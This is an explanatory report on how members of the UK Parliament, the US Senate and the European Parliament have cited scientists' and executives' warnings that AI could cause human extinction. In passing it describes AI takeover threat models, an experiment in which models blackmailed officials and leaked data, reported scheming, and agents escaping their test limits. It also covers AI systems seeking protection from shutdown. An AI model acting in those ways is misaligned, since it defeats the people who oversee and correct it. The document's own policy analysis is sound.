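# How legislators have cited scientists' and company leaders' warnings that AI could cause human extinction

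## Which warnings do legislators cite, and what do they say?

On 8 January 2026, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative member of the UK's House of Lords, told the House that people who had built modern artificial intelligence (AI) were warning that it could drive humanity extinct. As evidence, he read out a sentence that he said hundreds of AI experts had signed. He named Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, as signatories. He added that he did not pretend to be an expert himself. The speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a repost of Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament.

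Members of several national legislatures have argued this way since 2023. The claim is extraordinary, and few of them could defend it from their own knowledge, so they quote scientists, company leaders and public officials. They most often quote the sentence that Goldsmith read, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published in May 2023.

Three terms recur in the speeches. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many speakers say "existential risk" instead. The computer scientist Phil Blunsom treated the two as the same thing when giving evidence to a Lords committee, according to a UK Parliament transcript, but some academic writers also use "existential" for a permanent collapse with survivors. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical,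 is a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Brundage (2015) repeated it in a review of his book.

### The CAIS statement

The full statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, are the first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed below them. All three run frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Other signatories include Bill Gates, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. CAIS confirmed each signature by email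 or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also lists Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports signatories from more than two dozen countries.

CAIS noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed the statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta, had not signed either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, and the three are known as "the godfathers of AI", so a legislator who says that "the godfathers of AI" signed the statement is right about two of them.

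In a short preamble to the statement, CAIS wrote that people were discussing many risks from AI, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. The statement was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, so that each expert would know the others did too. Politicians can point to these experts when they raise a subject that might otherwise make them look foolish, as Goldsmith did when he told peers that the signatories could not be dismissed as Luddites or technophobes.

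The statement gives a legislator much less help with what to say next. On the day it was published, DW observed that the signatories had not specified what the risks were, how severe they were, how to mitigate them or who should be responsible. The statement also gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI would kill everybody, proposes no law and does not use the word "superintelligence". These gaps probably help explain why so many people signed, since a chief executive and a critic of his company could both sign without agreeing on any remedy.

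Some readers have also read too much into the word "alongside". It places extinction from AI among the problems that deserve worldwide effort, but leaves open whether extinction from AI is as likely as a pandemic or a nuclear war. CAIS blurred this distinction in the headline of its own press release, which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, the Conservative peer who opened the debate in which Goldsmith spoke, went further and added, as his own opinion, that extinction from AI should be *the* global priority, according to the text on Westminster Brief, a site that carries parliamentary debates.

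In its newsletter a week after the launch, CAIS described extinction as one of several risks, along with misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation, and spoke well of proposals to make developers legally liable for harm. The text that the scientists and executives signed includes none of this.

### How loss of control could lead to extinction

The statement does not explain how AI could cause extinction, so speakers who want to explain the danger draw on other sources, usually starting with loss of control. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, described two forms of this for the 8 January debate. In the passive form, people stop overseeing AI systems properly. The systems' decisions may be too fast or too opaque to check, or competition may push firms to automate more than they can supervise. In the active form, a system undermines human control, either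 because somebody designed it to or because of misalignment, which means AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

An AI system can be misaligned without malice if developers specify its objective badly, because it then pursues the objective they wrote down instead of the one they had in mind. The Library cited an experiment in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside an imaginary company and put them under pressure. Some models blackmailed officials and leaked sensitive information.

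When the Lords returned to the subject on 29 January, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, tried to explain how losing control of an AI system could lead to human extinction, in a debate reposted by Parallel Parliament (2026). In his account, an advanced system improves its own algorithms and designs better successors too quickly for people to intervene, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The system acquires resources, influence and protection from shutdown because these are useful for almost any long-term goal. People who might switch it off are then an obstacle, and the system might "sideline or even eliminate" them. Strasburger said the possible means included hacking power grids and engineering pathogens.

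In this argument, an AI system could kill everyone only if its goals clashed with human survival and it had the means to kill on that scale. On the second condition, the Library noted that some experts argue the risk becomes existential if the AI has been given, or has gained, control over things such as weapons or financial systems. As DW described his views, Bengio starts with a malicious person who instructs an AI to do harm, rather than with a misaligned AI.

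Experts disagree about how close superintelligence is. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer who spoke in the 29 January debate, said Hinton thinks it is close, while LeCun thinks it is a long way off and out of reach for systems built on language models. He placed Amodei and Hassabis between them. The Library wrote in its briefing that AI systems were not then capable of undermining human control. That statement now looks dated, because several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026. A Commons select committee asked the AI minister about them that September in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The extinction argument, though, requires a loss of control that people cannot reverse, and an escape from a test falls far short of that.

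### The open letters

Legislators often cite two other texts alongside the CAIS statement, both from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Each contains a specific request.

The earlier warning is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted developers to spend the time on shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.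 The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". The signatories come closest when they ask whether "we" should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

Bengio, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak all signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. It had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, and the institute's website has since shown 31,810. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that its staff had written the letter in consultation with a few experts, including Bengio and Russell, and that the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with every part and that somebody had added false names before the launch, and said it had tightened its checks.

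The later text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably". The prohibition would not cover most existing uses of AI. Extinction appears only in the introductory paragraph, as the last and gravest item in a list of concerns that begins with economic obsolescence.

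Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed this one too, as did many people from outside computer science. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlighted the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and seven former members of the US Congress. The site has recorded more than 71,000 signatures, including about 5,000 from a parallel petition.

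This text and the press release for its launch define superintelligence slightly differently. The text's introductory paragraph defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) required only "most" cognitive tasks. A prohibition using the second definition would take effect earlier. In the same press release, Russell said the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

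The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presented the 2025 call for a prohibition as building on the center's own statement, though the call goes much further. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the center's statement, which requests nothing specific. None of them appears among the prominent signatories that FLI published for the pause letter or among those it named for the prohibition. Legislators can therefore quote the three men on the danger, but cannot cite their signatures in support of a pause or a prohibition. The closest any of them comes to supporting either is a conditional remark by Hassabis at Davos in January 2026. The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath told the Lords that Hassabis had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

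The group ControlAI has also offered British parliamentarians a campaign statement to sign, which reports the CAIS statement and adds a request for binding regulation.

### Probability estimates

These texts give no probabilities, so speakers who want one have to look elsewhere. Fairfax told the Lords in January 2026 that the chief executive of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Three weeks later Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome "as bad as human extinction". He also cited reviews of expert opinion that suggested a 5% to 20% probability of "an existential catastrophe". Strasburger's two figures refer to different events, and he gave no date by which either might happen.

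An estimate of extinction risk doesn't call for any action, but legislators use such estimates to make inaction look reckless, often by comparing AI to aviation. In July 2023 Fairfax asked peers whether they would board an aeroplane whose engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Strasburger thought even 1% would be unthinkable in that industry. The comparison is effective, and it works for any figure well above zero, so it doesn't depend much on the exact number. But engineers base their estimates on test flights and crash records, while the figures for AI are personal judgments, however well informed, because there is no comparable record of extinctions.

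### Scientists, company leaders and officials

The scientists whom legislators quote, such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell, have authority because of their technical knowledge. Hinton has additional authority because he is warning about his own life's work, as Strasburger noted when he said that Hinton had dedicated himself to alerting the world to its dangers. The weakness of this authority is that equally distinguished scientists disagree, including LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

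Company leaders know what their firms plan to build, and they seem to be speaking against their own interest. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, relied on this in the 8 January debate. According to the text on Parallel Parliament, she said that even AI companies appeared to agree about the scale of the risk, citing the CAIS statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another peer said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". But the warning may also serve the executives' interest, because it makes their products sound powerful and could lead to strict rules that keep smaller rivals out. Newspapers raised both suspicions in 2023. The executives have also kept building AI, which a legislator can take as a sign of insincerity or, as Hunt did, as proof that competition makes each company feel compelled to go faster.

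Legislators also cite officials, who have no product to sell and in some cases have access to secret intelligence. In January 2026, the official whom British peers cited most was Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. In October 2025 he had spoken of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human oversight. He also said that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and the passage that the House of Lords Library reproduced does not mention extinction. Fairfax went straight from McCallum's words to the CAIS statement, as though it were an earlier version of the same warning, but McCallum's warning is much narrower. Former heads of state, such as Kaljulaid and Robinson, lend the prestige of their former offices but no special knowledge of AI.

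The scientists and company leaders who gave these warnings overlap. CAIS labelled each signatory on its page as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". It listed Hassabis and Amodei as scientists and Altman among the others, although all three were running AI companies. A legislator who calls Amodei only a leading scientist is correct but omits his financial stake.

### Citation and acknowledgement

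A legislator can report a warning without sharing it. Two invented sentences show the difference:

- Citation: "Hundreds of experts, among them the heads of the largest AI companies, have warned that AI could cause human extinction."
- Acknowledgement: "AI could cause human extinction, and this House must act on that."

The first sentence is true if the experts gave the warning, whatever the speaker believes, and anyone can check it against the source. The second makes the speaker's own claim about the world. Many speeches contain both. In an earlier debate, on a Lords committee's report about language models, Strasburger quoted the committee on how people might lose control of AI. He then said in his own voice that such systems might pursue goals like "eliminating or enslaving" the human race. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* shows that he immediately pleaded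 with peers not to conclude that he was "off with the fairies" and pointed them to a paragraph of the report for support. Citing a source in this way can help politicians regain some of the credibility they may lose by acknowledging the risk themselves.

Governments can also cite experts' concerns about AI without mentioning extinction. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then the British minister for AI and online safety, wrote that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". Three weeks later Fairfax made three requests of the government. The first, ahead of any ban or treaty, was to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat.

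## How did extinction warnings enter legislatures in 2023 and 2024?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before CAIS published its statement, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman about rules for AI. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, read out Altman's claim that the development of "superhuman machine intelligence" was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman had published the sentence on his blog in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. The exchange is in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

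"You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal continued, and he called that his own "biggest nightmare" in the long term. He asked what Altman's nightmare was, and whether Altman shared the concern. Altman didn't name one, and he didn't challenge Blumenthal's odd reading of a sentence about the survival of humanity. He replied that the effect on employment was hard to predict, that people should think of GPT-4 as a tool and not a creature, and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He said that some jobs would disappear and better ones would come.

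Blumenthal also asked the other two witnesses about jobs. Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about retraining. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, though perhaps not for 50 years. He added, "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment," and pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was.

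Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman, who was under oath, said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, none of which he described, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He neither repeated nor withdrew his claim that machines might end humanity, which had been read back to him a few minutes earlier. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, spoke next and soon asked about elections.

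Blumenthal used a strong warning about extinction from Altman, a leading AI executive, to introduce a discussion of unemployment. He may have been offering Altman a less awkward way to explain the statement, or he may have found job losses a more believable threat.

Extinction came up again when Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly as a result, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, "to kill all of us". Kennedy did not say that he believed these assumptions. He asked each witness to explain in plain English which rules they would impose if made king or queen for a day.

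Altman's proposals were much more specific than his description of his fears. He proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one American regulators apply to medicines, along with a monitoring agency and money for safety research. Montgomery wanted disclosure and a list of high-risk uses.

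Senator Lindsey Graham had also raised the idea of a licence, comparing AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor without permission. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she couldn't picture a scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman told her that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time, and not for what models could do at that time. The request for strict regulation was based on future systems, but the senators spent most of the hearing on present concerns such as fake election information, copyright and children's safety.

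### Westminster and the CAIS statement

On 25 January 2023, British Members of Parliament (MPs) on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there, for *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Cohen testified that superhuman AI posed a different class of risk from the others because it could kill everyone.

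Parliament as a whole was slower to take up AI. Opening a debate on 29 June 2023, the Conservative MP Matt Warman said he found it extraordinary that the House of Commons had never held a general debate on the subject (House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Three days earlier, Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a former bishop, had asked ministers in the House of Lords what they were doing to secure a global agreement on advanced AI. The minister, Viscount Camrose, answered that the government was working with other countries and would host a summit in the autumn (House of Lords, 26 June 2023).

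The Lords held a longer debate on 24 July, on a motion only to "take note" of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation (House of Lords Library, 2023). Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who sits with no party, opened the debate. He conceded that there had been "much hyperbole" but said that peers should still take existential risks seriously (House of Lords, 2023).

Ravensdale took his reasoning from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued for spending heavily on climate change because of the worst cases rather than the likely ones. If a disaster would be bad enough, even a small chance of it can account for most of the expected harm, so it makes sense to pay to reduce that chance. Ravensdale applied this to the possible arrival of a superintelligence, and reminded peers of the Aztecs, whose empire fell within months of seeing Cortés's sails. The argument can hold even if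 extinction is improbable, but it depends on some estimate of how likely extinction is and how much the proposed spending would reduce that likelihood, and Ravensdale gave neither.

His requests were modest compared with the danger he described. He argued that the government could not regulate what it did not understand, so he wanted a public research body for AI, modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. He also wanted ministers to give legal force to the five principles in their recent White Paper on AI.

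Less than eight weeks after the CAIS statement was published, Lord Fairfax of Cameron read it in full to the House of Lords. He named Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose leaders had signed it, and stressed that prominent Chinese academics had signed too. According to Parallel Parliament, he told peers that two decades of work had produced no credible plan for keeping advanced AI aligned and under control. He said this had led the signatories to act, and described them as "shouting 'Fire!'" in response.

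The list of companies was a fair summary, but Fairfax added the motive. Putting the statement after an argument about alignment research made it look like an endorsement of that argument.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer and former defence secretary who also spoke in the debate, had signed the statement in May, The Herald reported. He told the House that AI was, like climate change, "a potentially existential risk", but he didn't mention his signature or anyone else's. He then spent most of his speech on other matters, such as who in Whitehall was accountable for AI and whether the public would accept its use in weapons.

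Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, raised the March pause letter, and Camrose, replying for the government, agreed that guardrails for AI were among the most pressing issues of the time (House of Lords record).

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, instead warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract people from the opportunities and risks they already faced. She chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had just opened an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. She was also suspicious of the companies, and said her committee would try not to be taken in by their rosy promises or by "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation". She remarked how convenient it was for "big tech bros" that so few people understood the technology. The committee had not yet taken its main evidence, but it later reached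 a conclusion about extinction close to hers.

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell before the Senate

The next day, 25 July, Blumenthal's subcommittee met again, with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as witnesses. In this hearing, also printed under the title of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal told the witnesses that their written testimony had set out dangers up to "potentially even human extinction", and that many more experts than the three of them had mentioned it. Ten weeks earlier he had taken a sentence about extinction to be about employment. He was still worried about employment, and said in his July speech that job losses were potentially one of "the worst nightmares".

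All three witnesses had signed the CAIS statement, and Blumenthal seemed to allude to it when he referred to many other experts, but nobody named it during the hearing, which lasted two and a quarter hours. Senators could instead question the scientists directly, which made the record more useful because the three men described different dangers.

Amodei divided the risks by time. Bias, loss of privacy and misinformation were already present, misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and truly autonomous models might threaten humanity in the longer term. He focused on the second group, which he thought combined "imminence and severity". Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the models of mid-2023 could supply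 part of it, though unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, which would let many more people attempt large attacks.

Bengio was more concerned with loss of control. He said that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Altman had told senators that the technology could go "quite wrong". Bengio reminded them of this warning but made it slightly stronger, saying "terribly wrong".

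Russell discussed how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. He said that Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that people should expect such machines to take control. He compared the response since then to answering an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office message. He attributed the danger to badly specified objectives, and thought language models were even worse because nobody knows what their objectives are.

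Late in the hearing, Blumenthal said of superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," and suggested that it might be just a couple of years off. The witnesses had not agreed on that, and two of them corrected him. Blumenthal had applied Amodei's estimate of two to three years to superhuman AI, but Amodei had been talking about AI that could help with biological weapons. Amodei now said that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said it could be a few years or "a couple of decades", since nobody can predict research.

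They agreed more about remedies. Amodei proposed that outside auditors and government experts help test systems before release. He also wanted public funding for research on testing, because without reliable measurement a regulator would approve systems without being able to judge them, and he wanted to keep advanced chips away from hostile states. Russell supported licensing and a national agency. He wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and compulsory recall of systems that broke the rules. He argued that because a recall could put a company out of business, it would have a strong reason to understand what it was building.

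Bengio also wanted licences, international rules, and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. By his calculations, the right regulation might cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by a factor of 100. He gave no starting probability, so it is unclear how much risk would remain. He said some would remain because bad actors ignore rules, and that governments should therefore also pay for research into defences.

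None of the three used the hearing to press for the pause that Bengio and Russell had called for in March. Blumenthal raised it himself and said, "I don't think it's going to happen," describing a gold rush among companies. He wanted an agency that would enforce rules and develop countermeasures, and he used the warnings to argue that Congress should create it quickly. Hawley supported legislation for different reasons. His "true nightmare" was that one, two or three corporations would control AI and become governments unto themselves. Although their fears differed, the two senators published an outline that September for a law centred on a licensing body.

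### Von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the CAIS statement in full to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. She was giving her annual speech, which the Commission published as the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She listed what AI might do for health care, productivity and the climate, then said that Europe should not underestimate "the very real threats". She described the statement as a recent warning from hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts.

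She worded this carefully, stating herself that the threats were real but attributing to experts the claim that one of them was extinction.

The European Commission president drew several proposals from the warning. The most novel was a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research (ANSA, 2023). Senator Chris Coons had suggested the same model to Gary Marcus in the May hearing. Such a panel suits a warning that scientists dispute, because it establishes what is known before anyone decides what to do. The panel would serve a wider framework of minimum global standards for safe and ethical AI, described in Digital Watch's *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts towards AI global framework*.

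Mangin reports in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that von der Leyen also urged the Parliament and the member states to finish negotiating the AI Act "as soon as possible". The Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, two years before the CAIS statement, so the warning can't have been the reason for it, but it gave her a new argument for finishing it quickly. In the same speech, she announced that Europe would open its public supercomputers to AI companies. She evidently saw no conflict between quoting a warning about extinction and helping companies build more AI, and the text she quoted didn't rule out doing both.

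### Two British committees reach a judgment

The Commons committee that had heard Cohen in January, by then called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence: Interim Report* on 31 August 2023. The report identified twelve challenges in governing AI, including bias, privacy, copyright, liability and employment. The twelfth was the "existential challenge".

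The committee found that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and that if this was a possibility, governance had to protect national security. The MPs did not estimate the risk or endorse that view. They urged ministers to bring a short AI bill into the next session of Parliament, mainly because Britain might otherwise end up following rules made by the EU and the US. Ministers announced no such bill in November 2023. The committee continued its inquiry and on 8 November questioned Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the previous week's AI summit at Bletchley Park (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023)).

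Stowell's committee was much blunter in *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. It concluded that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. The committee considered such risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten, but said the government still had a duty to monitor every possibility.

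The committee distinguished catastrophe from extinction, defining a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain and caused tens of billions of pounds' worth of damage. It judged this unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and it was concerned that there were no agreed warning signs. It therefore called for mandatory safety tests on the most powerful models and described relying on companies' voluntary promises as naive. But it also believed that ministers were too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety and were neglecting the technology's benefits.

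Peers who take extinction seriously can accept much of this. A risk unlikely to arrive within ten years may still deserve attention now if preparing for it takes that long, and the CAIS statement gave no date. The main disagreement is over whether work on the distant risk takes effort away from the near one. Mandatory tests for dangerous abilities would help with both risks, which is probably why the committee could dismiss the fear of extinction and still recommend these tests, which Altman and Amodei had proposed to the Senate.

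Lord Strasburger cited the committee's report in the Lords that November to support his own warning, although the committee had judged fears like his to be overblown.

### The Senate's forum and the 2024 framework

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, and three colleagues from both parties held closed meetings with experts in the autumn of 2023. They devoted the eighth, on 6 December, to what they called "doomsday scenarios". Attendees included Bengio, Russell, senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had warned of extinction long before it was a common topic. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who considers such fears overblown, also attended.

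The public could read the participants' written statements but could not watch the discussion, and the senators announced no conclusions that day. In May 2024, a year after Blumenthal had read Altman's sentence back to him, the senators published a policy roadmap that mostly left the question to Senate committees. They asked the committees to define AGI, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and decide when the law should require developers to test a model before release.

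Four other senators had been more specific a month earlier. On 16 April 2024, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, sent Schumer's group a *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. It covered only the risk that a future model might help a hostile state or a criminal make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks.

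Their plan covered only the most advanced general models, and models meant for those four fields, and only if developers had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train them. It had three stages:

- Companies that sold or rented large amounts of AI hardware would report big purchases and know who their customers were.
- Developers would notify an oversight body before training such a model, and protect it against theft and misuse.
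- Developers would need a licence to release the model, which would depend on safeguards against the four dangers.

The senators left open whether the overseer should be a new agency, an existing one or a body drawn from several departments.

Much of the senators' proposal resembles what witnesses had requested in 2023, especially the licence Altman wanted and the tests Amodei wanted. It also addresses the danger Amodei raised, that people would misuse AI. Bengio and Russell were mainly concerned that a machine would escape human control of its own accord, which is not one of the four risks the proposal covers. The senators wanted to act on extreme risks and chose those that resemble threats governments already police. This was a sensible way to win support, but the proposal left out extinction itself.

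On 23 May 2024 Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister in Britain, reported to MPs on a summit in Seoul. He recalled that 28 countries and the EU had agreed at Bletchley that AI should be "safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" (House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024)). Neither the people who signed the CAIS statement nor those who refused to would have reason to oppose that wording.

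By the end of 2024, legislators who wanted to raise extinction could quote official records instead of an executive's old blog posts. The CAIS statement was in the records of the Lords and the European Parliament, and two of the field's best-known scientists had given sworn testimony to senators. Legislators who disagreed could cite the Lords committee. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law aimed at extinction risk. On 19 December, Romney and his three allies, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced their framework as a bill, which would have set up an AI safety office in the Department of Commerce. The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney left the Senate.

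## How have campaign groups brought the warnings to legislators?

The CAIS statement was on the parliamentary record by the end of 2024, but few British legislators had reason to look it up. García Martínez was a policy adviser at ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, and she briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimated that 80% to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used it for small tasks, such as help with a speech. Their offices couldn't easily fill the gaps in their knowledge, because an MP usually has only three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

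ControlAI offered these offices somebody with the time to explain the subject, and then asked the politicians to sign a public statement.

### From a cold email to a speech

ControlAI's staff contact legislators cold, brief them, ask for their signatures, encourage them to make public statements and then seek action in Parliament, according to an assessment of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

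García Martínez began with politicians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow. More strangers agreed to meet her than she had expected. If they didn't reply, she wrote again, because getting an answer often depended on her email being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested.

Two ControlAI staff usually led each briefing, which took about 45 minutes. García Martínez explained that if she just told a legislator that AI posed an extinction risk, they would likely ask "How so?", and she would then have to prove a claim that she admitted she lacked the standing to prove. So she quoted the CAIS statement and put the list of signatories on the table. She explained who Hinton and Bengio were, pointed out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and watched the legislator read down the page. Sometimes one would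 remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Lord Goldsmith, who has signed ControlAI's own statement, later used the CAIS text in the same way in the Lords.

Some legislators were surprised, or even uncomfortable, to learn that leaders of the companies building the technology had also signed a warning about it. García Martínez told them that she had reacted the same way and had asked herself what was driving the concern. By then the legislators usually wanted to know too, so she could start explaining how companies develop advanced AI.

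Other legislators suspected that the chief executives were hyping AI to attract investors. García Martínez thought this was fair, but answered that Bengio and Hinton gave the same warning, that Hinton had left Google to do so, and that current and former employees had repeated it, some of them willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. This is a reasonable defence of the warning, but it relies on people other than the executives, whose names had made the pitch so striking.

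When she discussed loss of control, she also quoted Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had said in Munich in early 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". She cited an experiment in which advanced models had schemed, and brought newspaper articles, which politicians often asked to keep. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them.

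Politicians who sign something have to be able to explain why, so García Martínez looked for lines they could repeat. One was "AI is grown, not built". Engineers train a model on data instead of writing code for each of its abilities, and even they can't easily tell how the result works.

She didn't persuade everyone. One politician's staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and one parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks.

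ControlAI publishes the names of legislators who agree to sign its *Campaign Statement*. On the statement's web page, it invites any MP or peer who would be happy to have their "name and face appear here" to send an email. García Martínez treated signatures as the best test of a briefing, since politicians are usually too polite to tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time.

Some signatories then speak or write in public, including Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who argued for an international moratorium in early 2026. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cited Amodei, Hassabis and the head of MI5, and named ControlAI among the organisations that had called for a prohibition. ControlAI also advises on "legislation, amendments, and debates" in Parliament. It helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, with an amendment in March 2026 that would let ministers shut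 down data centres in an emergency. It also drafted the ban on superintelligence that Sobel introduced that September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

The group also encourages constituents to write to their legislators. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and by May 2026 the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimated that these emails alone had led to only five to ten signatures, so the meetings seem to have mattered far more.

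### What the signatories agree to

In the first of the campaign statement's four sentences, signatories report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This only cites their view, so a legislator who thinks they are wrong could still sign. Even Baroness Stowell's committee, which judged fears of extinction exaggerated, could have accepted the sentence as true.

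According to the second sentence, specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, boosts growth, innovation and public services. Legislators can therefore sign without opposing AI in general.

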